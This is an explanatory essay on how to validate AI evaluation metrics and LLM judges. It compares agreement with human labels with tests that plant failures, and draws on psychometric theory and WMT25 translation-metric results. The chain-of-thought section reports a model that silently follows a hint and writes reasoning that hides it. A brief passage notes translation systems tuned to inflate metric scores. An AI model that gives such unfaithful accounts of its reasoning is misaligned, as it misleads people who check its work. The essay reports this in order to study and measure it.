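# What makes an AI evaluation metric valid: agreement with human labels versus detecting hidden failures

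## What does it mean to test an evaluation metric?

An evaluation metric is a procedure that turns an AI system's output into a score. Some metrics are formulas that count words shared between texts, some are models trained for the job, and some are large language models instructed to grade a text (LLM judges). Developers use metrics to compare systems, clean training data and choose among candidate answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Metrics can be wrong, so researchers test them too, a practice called meta-evaluation. They mostly check whether a metric's scores agree with human labels, or whether it exposes failures, including some that people and other metrics miss.

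Suppose a language model summarizes a hospital letter in ten sentences. Nine match the letter, but the tenth dates the patient's operation 12 May instead of 12 March. A common kind of metric scores a summary by the share of its sentences that the source supports. *PrefixNLI* (2025), a paper on detecting false statements while a model is still writing, scores finished summaries this way. The hospital summary gets 0.9, but how would anyone know whether that score is right?

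What it means to test a metric depends on what its score is supposed to represent. A score of 0.9 is correct as the share of supported sentences, but it is badly wrong as a sign that the clinic can send the summary out, since the patient will act on the one false sentence. The score also doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made. In the error typology of *FRSUM* (2022), a wrong date is a "circumstance error", a different category from a wrong name. But *CHI* (2026) points out that a single faithfulness score treats three wrong names and three wrong numbers as the same.

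A construct is the property a metric is meant to measure, such as faithfulness or coherence. Unlike a word count, it can't be read directly off a text. A metric is valid if it measures the construct its makers claim it measures, though theories of measurement differ on what exactly that requires. It is reliable if repeated or independent measurements give the same result, right or wrong. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that random errors, which cancel out over many measurements, reduce reliability, while systematic errors, which push scores the same way every time, reduce validity.

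A metric can be reliable and still useless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a metric to a thermometer stuck at one reading. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a less extreme case, based on re-scoring a study of language models working in a team. The study was meant to measure false assertions, but the judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts, even when a model was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the fault when the researchers scored their labels the same way. Their agreement didn't prevent the error because they were all asked the wrong question.

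Reliability still matters as a first test. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes checking whether a judge's ratings stay consistent when its prompt is reworded, and comparing the judge with people only if it passes.

### Faithful to a source, or faithful to a process

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for two constructs that call for very different tests.

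A summary is faithful if the source text supports everything in it. Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), in *Trust but Verify*, use "factuality" only for agreement with the real world. If the hospital letter had the wrong date and the model silently corrected it, the summary would be factual but unfaithful. The exact definition of faithfulness varies between papers. *Trust but Verify* counts omissions as unfaithful, while the grading prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) covers only what a sentence claims. Under that prompt, one unsupported claim makes the sentence unfaithful, and doubtful cases fail. Under any of these definitions, the evidence is available, and a person with the letter and the summary can find the false date.

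An explanation of a model's answer is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. The explanation might be a heat map over the input words, or a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before it answers. There is no reference answer to check the explanation against, because the process is a long series of numerical operations inside the model. A reader can judge only the explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The worst outcome may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misrepresents how the model made its prediction.

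Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) give an example in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. They gave a multiple-choice mathematics problem to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Without a hint, the model answered E, which was wrong. With a hint pointing to the correct option, B, it wrote a clean derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. The switch suggests that the model chose B because of the hint. Someone who saw only the second response would see good reasoning followed by a correct answer.

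Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model's hidden process, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. On this view, human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, even when they are labeled as faithfulness ratings. Other researchers still collect such ratings. Angdembay and colleagues, for example, tested their metrics against a benchmark in which human annotators had marked chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful.

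### Two accounts of a good metric

On the first account, a metric is good to the extent that it reproduces careful human judgement. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, call this a widely accepted belief in their field, and published practice supports them. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, reviewed the papers that introduced well-known text metrics, from the word-overlap formulas of the early 2000s to recent LLM judges, and found that most offered a correlation with human ratings as initial proof. To test a metric this way, researchers have people rate a set of outputs, score the same outputs with the metric, and measure how closely the two sets of scores agree. Researchers often also calibrate the metric to the human labels by adjusting its threshold or prompt until its scores match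 them.

Testing a metric against human labels makes sense because no formal specification of a good summary exists, people are the ones who read summaries, and the metric is a cheap substitute for asking them. This approach assumes that careful people can recognise the construct when they see it, and that their mistakes are few or cancel out. Researchers call labels that they treat as the truth "gold-standard" labels. Medical researchers have grown wary of the phrase. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a guide to screening tests, prefers "reference standard" because the standard can itself be in doubt. Human labels of a summary's faithfulness can certainly be in doubt too.

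On the second account, a metric is good to the extent that it reveals failures. A metric that matches a proofreader perfectly also repeats the proofreader's mistakes, so if the proofreader misses the error in "12 May", the metric will miss it too. Agreement can also arise for the wrong reasons. Dai and colleagues describe metrics that correlated well with human ratings of factual consistency, but whose scores didn't change when testers replaced every person's name in a summary with a different one.

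Replacing the names is a planted failure, an error the tester adds on purpose and can therefore locate. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) built its protocol on this idea. A language model rewrote reference texts at six levels of damage, from plain paraphrase to severe fabrication, and the test was whether each metric's scores fell as the damage rose. Nobody had to rate the texts, since the order of quality was fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues require a valid judge to change its verdict when an edit changes the construct, and also to keep its verdict under a benign edit, one that leaves the construct unchanged. Without the second condition, a metric that flagged every edit would pass. Natural failures, which arise in ordinary use, are harder to test with because no one has a list of them. Hidden failures, which ordinary human review and existing metrics do not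 reveal, are harder still.

This second account still relies on people to decide what counts as a failure, even though it doesn't rely on them to notice every failure in a finished text. Eigler and colleagues' method works only once someone has specified which errors a metric should detect, and Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide which edits changed the correct verdict. The account also assumes that the errors people think to plant resemble the errors that models make.

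A single study can use both accounts. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how closely its metrics' rankings of outputs match human ratings, and separately how the metrics respond to outputs that a model has deliberately made worse or harmlessly reworded. Eigler and colleagues checked that their planted damage was a fair test by seeing whether it ranked metrics in the same order as human ratings did, so human judgement was still their final standard.

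### Ten summaries, two metrics

An invented example is enough to define the statistics that both accounts use. A careful reader has labelled ten summaries of hospital letters. The first six are sound. Summaries 7 to 9 are slightly unfaithful because they add harmless background that isn't in the letters. Summary 10 has the false date. Metrics A and B both start from the same support scores for each sentence in a summary. Metric A takes the average of those scores, metric B takes the lowest, and each flags any summary that scores below 0.70.

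| Summary | Human label | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | sound | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 3 | sound | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 4 | sound | 0.84 | 0.40 (flag) |
| 5 | sound | 0.80 | 0.20 (flag) |
| 6 | sound | 0.66 (flag) | 0.10 (flag) |
| 7 | unfaithful, minor | 0.55 (flag) | 0.50 (flag) |
| 8 | unfaithful, minor | 0.50 (flag) | 0.45 (flag) |
| 9 | unfaithful, minor | 0.45 (flag) | 0.35 (flag) |
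| 10 | unfaithful, false date | 0.90 | 0.00 (flag) |

Metric A matches the human label on eight summaries out of ten, and metric B on seven. But a metric that never flagged anything would match on six, so raw agreement can make a poor metric look good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The reader and metric A each mark four summaries in ten as unfaithful. Two raters doing that at random would agree 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 of the time, so metric A's kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. Kappa is 0.44 for metric B and 0 for the metric that never flags anything. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and a negative kappa is worse than chance.

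Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a metric flags: three of four for A, four of four for B. Specificity is the share of sound outputs that it leaves alone, which is five of six for A and three of six for B. Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be right, three of four for A and four of seven for B. (Ryan and colleagues use "sensitivity" in another sense, for how often a damaged output scores below its original.)

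Precision needs the most care because it depends on how common failures are. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* makes the same point about disease. Suppose metric A keeps its sensitivity and specificity, but only 10 summaries in 1,000 are unfaithful. It will flag seven or eight of those, along with about 165 of the 990 faithful ones, so its precision drops from 75% to about 4%.

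All of these figures depend on the cutoff of 0.70. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cutoff. It is the chance that the metric scores a random failure as worse than a random sound output, with ties counted as half. Four failures and six sound summaries make 24 pairs. Metric A scores the failure lower in 19 of them, for an AUROC of 0.79, and metric B in 16, for 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5, and anything lower means that the metric scores failures as better than sound outputs more often than not. Angdembay and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.349 for a standard metric of explanation faithfulness, which scores a chain of thought by how much the answer depends on each step.

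Correlation is the oldest of these statistics in the field. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. If sound summaries are labelled 1 and unfaithful ones 0, the Pearson correlation between score and label is 0.66 for metric A and 0.36 for metric B. The Spearman and Kendall versions use only rank order. Dai and colleagues distinguish system-level correlation, which averages each summarising system's scores and then compares the averages, from summary-level correlation, which compares the summaries of each source text separately and averages the results. A metric can do well at the first and poorly at the second. *TRUE* (2022), a large comparison of factual-consistency metrics, recommends reporting AUROC instead of correlations because it is easier to interpret and act on.

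| Statistic | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.66 | 0.36 |

Metric A does best on every measure except sensitivity, and it misses the false date in summary 10. Changing the cutoff would not fix this, because metric A would need a cutoff above 0.90 to flag that summary, and it would then also flag five of the six sound summaries. Metric A averages over sentences, so one bad sentence barely lowers the score when the other nine are good. Metric B has the opposite weakness, since one awkward paraphrase is enough to make a sound summary fail.

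None of these statistics gives the wrong operation date more weight than the harmless background in summaries 7 to 9. Translation researchers often weight errors by severity. In the human ratings that *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) works with, a major error carries a penalty of five points and a minor one a penalty of one. Applying the same weights to the metrics' own mistakes gives metric A a total of six (five for the missed date and one for a false alarm) and metric B a total of three, which reverses their order. The data don't determine the choice of five, and *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* concedes that no true ranking of metrics exists to settle such choices. Rankings of real metrics can also change with the statistic used. *BUMP* (2022) tested metrics on pairs of summaries, one of each pair with a planted error, and ranking them by how often they scored the faulty summary lower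 gave a different order from ranking them by AUROC.

Suppose the careful reader had missed the false date and marked summary 10 as sound. Metric A's agreement with the labels would rise to nine in ten and its kappa to 0.78. Metric B's agreement would fall to six in ten and its kappa to 0.31, because its most important flag, the one on summary 10, would now count as a mistake.

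## What does measurement theory say makes a measure valid?

Metric B lost credit for catching the false date because the careful reader had overlooked it. Psychologists faced the same problem with intelligence and personality tests decades before anyone scored summaries by machine, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary for it from psychology. The psychologists' theories define validity differently and give different weight to agreement with labels and to the detection of planted failures.

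### Agreement with a standard

The oldest approach is to judge a test by its correlation with an outside standard, called the criterion. As Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, an investigator gives people the test, obtains an independent criterion measure for the same people, and computes a correlation. This is a study of predictive validity if the criterion is measured later, as job performance is after an aptitude test, and of concurrent validity if both are measured at about the same time. One of their examples is a multiple-choice spelling test offered as a substitute for taking dictation. An automatic metric offered as a substitute for human grading plays much the same role.

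Judging a measure by its correlation with a criterion works well when the criterion is what people care about. An employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but if scores on a block test predict good work, that correlation is all the evidence the employer needs. The method works less well when the criterion is only another sign of the property being measured.

Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, uses apples to illustrate the problem with validating a measure against a criterion. Suppose someone sorts good apples from bad by colour. To check whether colour identifies the good ones, they must already know which apples are good, and that knowledge needs its own criterion. Anyone who doubts that criterion needs another to test it against, and so on. The regress stops only at a criterion that nobody has reason to doubt, such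 as performance on tasks nearly identical to those of the job being assessed.

For summary faithfulness, a label from someone who has checked every statement in the summary against the hospital letter comes fairly close to that. Nothing comes close for explanation faithfulness if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people cannot judge it.

### When no standard is good enough

Cronbach and Meehl had served on an American Psychological Association committee that had to decide what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. The committee could find no adequate criterion for many personality tests. Suppose a psychologist suspects that people who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a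 desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. The test and the psychiatrist's rating are both imperfect measures, and calling either one the criterion doesn't make it more accurate.

Their alternative was construct validity. The investigator sets out a theory of the construct, including what it should and shouldn't correlate with, and checks whether the scores match those predictions. They called the theory's system of laws a "nomological network".

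In their invented example, a test called X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. By itself, this correlation supports only predictions about sweating. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The case that X measures proneness to anxiety rests on this whole pattern of results, not on any single criterion.

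Differences between groups also count as evidence of validity. Thurstone and Chave tested a scale of attitudes toward the church by comparing churchgoers with people who didn't attend. Identical scores for the two groups would have been strong evidence against the scale. Perfect separation would also have been a bad sign, because attendance isn't the same as attitude, so the groups' scores should overlap. Similarly, a faithfulness metric should usually score a strong summarising system above a weak one, but if it scored every summary from one system above every summary from the other, it would probably be responding to their writing styles.

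Cronbach and Meehl consider retesting people after a deliberate intervention more powerful than retesting them after time has simply passed. They borrow the example of coaching pupils for a test of intellectual functioning. If coaching improves the pupils' intellectual work at school, a valid test should register the change. If it improves only their test-taking, a test that responds to it has poor validity. Planted failures and benign edits apply the same logic to AI metrics, since a valid metric should respond to the failures but not to the benign edits.

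A failed prediction is hard to interpret because the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been faulty. Suppose a tester changes "12 March" to "12 May" in a summary of a letter, and the metric's score stays the same. The metric may be insensitive to dates. But the letter might mention both dates, so that the edited sentence is still true, or the editing script might have failed to run. Cronbach and Meehl allow developers to attribute the failure to the theory rather than the test, but only if they then build a better theory and test it on new data.

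Construct validation also allows a measure to become more trusted than the criterion it was first checked against. Thermometers were first judged by whether they agreed with touch. Mercury thermometers did, and they also gave different observers the same reading and made other regularities, such as the melting points of materials, more precise. By the time kinetic theory explained why mercury expands with heat, touch had become minor and unreliable evidence of temperature. A metric could become more trusted than its human labels in the same way, but it would need comparable evidence. A developer doesn't provide that evidence just by pointing to disagreements and declaring the annotators wrong.

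Cronbach and Meehl thought all this evidence could rarely be reduced to one number, but they showed how to set limits on how much of a test's variance reflects the intended trait. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then, tentatively, at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share therefore lies between 36% and 84%, and more studies would narrow that range.

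### Agreement where it should be, and nowhere else

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned part of this programme into a procedure. It checks that measures of the same trait agree even when they use different methods (convergent evidence) and that measures of different traits do not agree too closely (discriminant evidence).

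Campbell and Fiske point out that every test combines a trait with a method, and that the method itself affects the scores. Early studies of ratings had already found "halo effects". In one study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated 0.63, which the psychologist E. L. Thorndike thought unreasonably high. The raters' general impression of each teacher had probably influenced both ratings.

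Researchers need at least two traits and two methods to separate the effects of trait from those of method. In the following invented figures, people and an LLM judge each score the same summaries for faithfulness and fluency. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and the others are correlations.

| | People: faithfulness | People: fluency | Judge: faithfulness | Judge: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
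| People: faithfulness | (0.80) | | | |
| People: fluency | 0.30 | (0.85) | | |
| Judge: faithfulness | 0.50 | 0.55 | (0.95) | |
| Judge: fluency | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 | (0.95) |

Campbell and Fiske first check whether the correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait are well above zero, which is one of four checks they apply to such a table. Here the correlations are 0.50 for faithfulness and 0.60 for fluency. Someone who reported only the 0.50 could present the judge as a moderate success.

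That 0.50 should also be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, but the judge's faithfulness score correlates 0.55 with people's fluency ratings. Ideally, it should also exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. The judge's two scores correlate 0.80, so it gives nearly the same score for both traits, while people distinguish between them (0.30). Finally, the pattern of correlations among traits should be the same for every method. Checking this requires at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation between them.

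Published results were often worse than this. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data from 1934 on schoolchildren's character. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, almost as high as the ratings' reliabilities (0.82 and 0.80). But classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In a 1937 study of animals, hunger and thirst measured on an activity wheel correlated 0.87, about as closely as each measure correlated with itself on a retest. The scores seem to have depended more on the use of the wheel than on which drive it was meant to measure.

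The same paper treats reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Agreement between methods is evidence of reliability when the methods are very similar, and of validity when they are very different. By that standard, agreement between two language models working from the same grading prompt is stronger evidence of reliability than of validity.

### Does validity belong to the test or to its interpretation?

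Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, was the most influential of the later theorists who widened the idea of construct validity. His 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment* described validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. Validity is a property of what the scores mean, so calling a test valid requires saying what it is valid for. Metric A might be valid for comparing two summarising systems but not for clearing a single summary to go to a patient. Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as part of validity.

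Messick named two ways for a measure to go wrong. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as a faithfulness metric would if it checked only names, or too broad and pick up something irrelevant, as the judge in the table does with fluency. He acknowledged that people will argue over what is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Researchers have the same kind of disagreement about whether omissions make a summary unfaithful.

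Michael Kane made this approach more practical. As Hathcoat describes it, a developer first writes out the chain of inferences that leads from a score to a conclusion or decision, then tests those inferences. Bolder claims need stronger evidence. If a teacher uses twenty questions on hypothesis testing to grade a course, it may be enough to check that they match what the course set out to teach. Claiming that the same questions measure statistical aptitude would require much more evidence.

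In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) rejected this whole development. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On their account, validity is a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has evidence for it.

Borsboom's 2003 dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, argues the case at greater length. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of lightning, because both depend on the same electrical discharge and its distance from the observer, but measuring one is not measuring the other. Correlation also depends on which objects are in the sample. A metre stick works well on rods of equal length, although its readings don't vary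 and so can't correlate with anything. Likewise, if nearly all the summaries in a test set are equally faithful, even an excellent metric will correlate poorly with human labels.

Borsboom uses a one-question "number test" to argue against the view that validity belongs to interpretations. The test asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130, and the evidence strongly supports the interpretation that their answers measure nothing of psychological interest. That interpretation is therefore valid even though the test obviously isn't, so the validity of an interpretation must be different from the validity of a test.

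Borsboom also objects to combining measurement, prediction and social benefit in one judgement, because they can conflict. When groups differ in how widely their abilities are spread, a test that measures every group equally well will generally predict job performance differently in each. Choosing the candidates who will perform best then requires a different cutoff for each group, which many people would consider unfair.

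A drawback of the causal definition is that it makes validity all or nothing, and therefore easy to achieve. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, had argued that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can strengthen or weaken it. Under Borsboom's definition, the height of grass is a valid measure of the quality of the seed, and if a gardener has mown half the lawn, it is also a valid measure of where the mower has been. Borsboom treats a test's precision and bias as separate questions. By this definition metric A is probably valid, since unsupported sentences do lower its score. Giving 0.90 to the summary with the false date would make it a poor measure of faithfulness, but still a valid one. This position is consistent, but it won't help a clinic choose between metrics.

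Hathcoat asks how anyone would establish the causal link, and observes that the theory's defenders have given few details. Showing that a statistical model fits the scores isn't enough, because other models may fit equally well. The defenders' best example is a task in which children predict which way a balance scale will tip. Psychologists have theories about the strategies children use at each stage of development, and can use them to predict which problems a child at a given stage will get wrong. The test makers therefore start with an account of how the attribute produces the answers. Few tests of personality or critical thinking have such an account. Hathcoat adds that, on the causal view, anyone who doubts that such attributes exist must reject every claim to have measured them, while Kane's approach is neutral on whether they exist.

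The advocates of the causal view took some time to reach it. In an earlier paper, *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh defined a test as valid if it is true that its scores measure the attribute. But they found that whether this is true depends on which theory of measurement one adopts, and that neither logic nor data forces the choice. They concluded, to their own surprise, that Messick was right to see norms and values in validity. Borsboom withdraws support for that conclusion in the preface to the dissertation.

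The two camps disagree less about what evidence to collect than about how to define validity. Messick thought that studies of how scores respond to experimental treatment, or differ between groups and over time, were probably more informative than the usual tables of correlations. He thought that directly studying the processes behind people's answers might be the most informative. Borsboom and colleagues also want validation research to concentrate on those processes. Hathcoat notes that someone who follows Kane can adopt "differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores" as the claim to defend.

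### Where labels and planted failures fit

Agreement with human labels is a type of criterion evidence called concurrent validity evidence. It is strong evidence if the labels are as trustworthy as researchers assume. If they aren't, the correlation is only convergent evidence and also needs discriminant evidence, as the table of faithfulness and fluency scores illustrates.

Planted failures are experimental evidence. Cronbach and Meehl treat an experiment as one useful kind of evidence among several. On the causal view, it is close to a direct test, because the tester changes the attribute and checks whether the score changes. *AutoMetrics* applies these categories from psychology to its own two kinds of test.

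This way of matching tests to theories is useful but only approximate, partly because an edit may change more than the construct. When a language model rewrites a text to add fabrications, as in Eigler and colleagues' protocol, the result may also be longer or clumsier than the original. If a metric's score then falls, the clumsiness may be the cause. Swapping a date leaves almost everything else unchanged, but it tests only one kind of error. Comparing scores with those for benign edits of similar length and style helps rule out these other causes.

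Changing one text is also different from comparing different texts. Borsboom says that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their IQ scores, but makes no claim about what produces one person's score. A planted-failure test usually compares a text with an altered copy of itself, whereas people mostly use metrics to compare different texts. Metric B's score might fall every time someone planted an error, and metric B would still rank summary 6, which is sound, below summary 7, which isn't (0.10 against 0.50). The experiment would show that errors affect the score, but not that they are the main reason scores differ between summaries.

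Labels have the opposite weakness. They come from the natural range of outputs that users care about, but each label is itself a measurement that needs validating like any other. An annotator's verdict depends on the guidelines, the time available and how carefully they read. People can be valid instruments in the causal sense. When a reader compares the summary with the letter and marks it unfaithful because the dates differ, the error has caused the label. But a correlation between labels and scores doesn't show that errors caused both. If fluent prose sways both the annotators and the metric, they may agree because of the fluency rather than the errors.

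### What AI researchers have made of this

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply these theories to generative AI. They argue that evaluating it is a measurement problem like those social scientists have long faced with ideology or democracy. Their framework, adapted from political science, has four levels. The "background concept" is the whole range of meanings people attach to a term. The "systematized concept" is one explicit definition, including the concept's observable signs and how they combine. The third level is the instruments, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules, and the fourth is the measurements they produce.

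Their main example is measuring how much a system's output demeans social groups. A researcher might choose particular groups, define demeaning text through patterns such as equating people with animals or diseases, and count those patterns. After making these choices, the researcher decides whether experts, members of the groups or crowdworkers should do the counting. Separating these steps lets people who can't read the code object to the definition. In one industry evaluation, someone pointed out that the researchers' list of patterns omitted calling disabled people "inspirational".

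Wallach and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often go from a loose idea to an instrument without explicitly defining the concept. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, asked crowdworkers to apply broad definitions of a stereotype. The workers had to fill the gaps with their own understandings, and may have disagreed about whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. The same can happen with faithfulness if annotators aren't told how to treat omissions or harmless background information. Any metric calibrated to their labels will then reflect a mixture of definitions.

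The framework lists seven ways to examine validity. Several are familiar from psychology, including convergent and discriminant validity, predictive validity and the consequences of measurement. Another, "hypothesis validity", asks whether the measurements agree with what researchers already know about the concept. Planted failures fit best under hypothesis validity, since the tester already knows that the damaged text is worse. Wallach and colleagues also argue that checking an instrument against labelled data is not enough. They call this "a single, very narrow definition of validity", and note that widely used labels may never have been properly validated themselves.

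Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the claim that an evaluation is meant to support. If an AI system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, that is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The textbook claim concerns a criterion, something researchers can measure directly, while the claim about reasoning concerns a construct. The wider the gap between what researchers measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need.

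They discuss five forms of validity: content, criterion, construct, external (whether results carry over to other settings) and consequential. Like Kane, they attach validity to claims, and they acknowledge that Borsboom and colleagues disagree. They also criticise earlier work on AI evaluation for concentrating on how to design better measurements. An imperfect measurement can still support a modest claim, and they think it is more practical to work out which claims the existing tests support than to build a new test for each one. By this reasoning, a developer whose metric agrees with human labels on news summaries can claim that it reproduces those annotators' judgements on similar texts. The developer needs further evidence to claim that the metric measures faithfulness or that it will catch dangerous errors in hospital letters.

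Some of these claims have legal consequences. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk, and the developer of a model classified this way has considerably more obligations. If the benchmarks don't measure risk, the classification may mean very little.

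## What does agreement with human labels establish?

When a metric is meant to measure something that depends on what readers need, such as whether a translation reads naturally, matching careful readers' judgements gives a developer most of what they want. Labels on real outputs can also expose failures that no tester would have thought to plant. Machine translation is a good example because it has the longest record of testing metrics against people. Every year WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, gathers translations from competing systems, has people rate them, and ranks metrics by how well their scores match the ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 16 language pairs and about 20 translation systems for each. For 14 of the pairs, annotators marked the errors in each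 translation and then scored it from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). Each of these translations received two independent judgements.

Some systems had translated into Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or had written Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. The organisers had screened the systems with automatic metrics without detecting these errors, which human annotators later noticed. Lavie and colleagues then tested how well a second set of human ratings and various automatic metrics could identify the translations that the first annotators had rated below 10. They used F1, a single figure that is high only when precision and sensitivity are both high. The second annotators reached 98% for Egyptian Arabic and 86% for Serbian, while the best metrics reached 84% and 74%, even with cutoffs chosen in hindsight to suit each metric. Several metrics built on language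 models scored 76% on the Arabic, the same as a dummy metric that never received the translation. For Icelandic, however, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored higher than the second annotators, at 54% compared with 46%.

Human labels also allow very different metrics to be compared on one scale. The 2025 round compared 48 metrics, from word-counting formulas to large language models, and a one-point gain means something different on each. When two systems differed by about 3 points on BLEU, the best-known word-counting metric, there was an 80% chance that the human ratings also showed a significant difference. For BLEU's own significance test, a gap of only 0.87 points gave the same confidence. A gain of 1 or 2 BLEU points can therefore be statistically significant even if human raters would not confirm it.

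Human ratings are also harder to exploit. Many translation systems generate several candidates and use a metric to choose among them. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Nagata, Perrella and colleagues (2025) warn that their automatic ranking may favour these systems and say that the human ranking will replace it.

### Whole systems and single outputs

A metric can rank systems well while judging their individual outputs poorly, because averaging cancels most of the random error in its scores. Suppose every translation from system 1 is 2 points better, on a 100-point scale, than system 2's translation of the same text, and the metric's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single text, the metric prefers the better translation about 53% of the time. Its average scores over 1,000 texts rank the two systems correctly about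 99% of the time.

WMT therefore measures agreement at both levels. For whole systems, it uses "soft pairwise accuracy", which checks whether the human scores and the metric's scores support the same statistical conclusion about which system in each pair is better. Guessing gives about 0.5. For single passages, or segments, it uses a measure from *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), which is the share of translation pairs on which the metric and the human agree on which is better or agree that the two are tied. Metrics that output long decimals almost never produce ties, so the procedure treats small gaps between their scores as ties. Deutsch and colleagues found that older correlation measures handled ties so badly that developers could sometimes game them.

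The following results from 2025 are averages over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations.

| Metric | What it is | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | language model with a grading prompt | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | metric built on OpenAI's o3 | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | language model with a grading prompt | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | overlap of character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
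| BLEU | overlap of word sequences | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | neural metric trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | dummy given only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | dummy given only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that newer ones have since replaced, came first at the system level. At the segment level, it scored slightly below a dummy metric that had no access to the text being translated. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the old overlap formulas did on segments. They suspect that the harder texts, longer segments and wider range of languages contributed, but they don't claim to have explained the result.

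Averaging doesn't help when a metric's errors all favour the same system. Some of the translation systems had been tuned on automatic metrics, which tends to raise those metrics' scores more than it improves the translations. When Lavie and colleagues kept only the systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. COMET-22 was the same in both comparisons, so its lower figure was partly a result of how other people had used it.

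### From BLEU to sentinels

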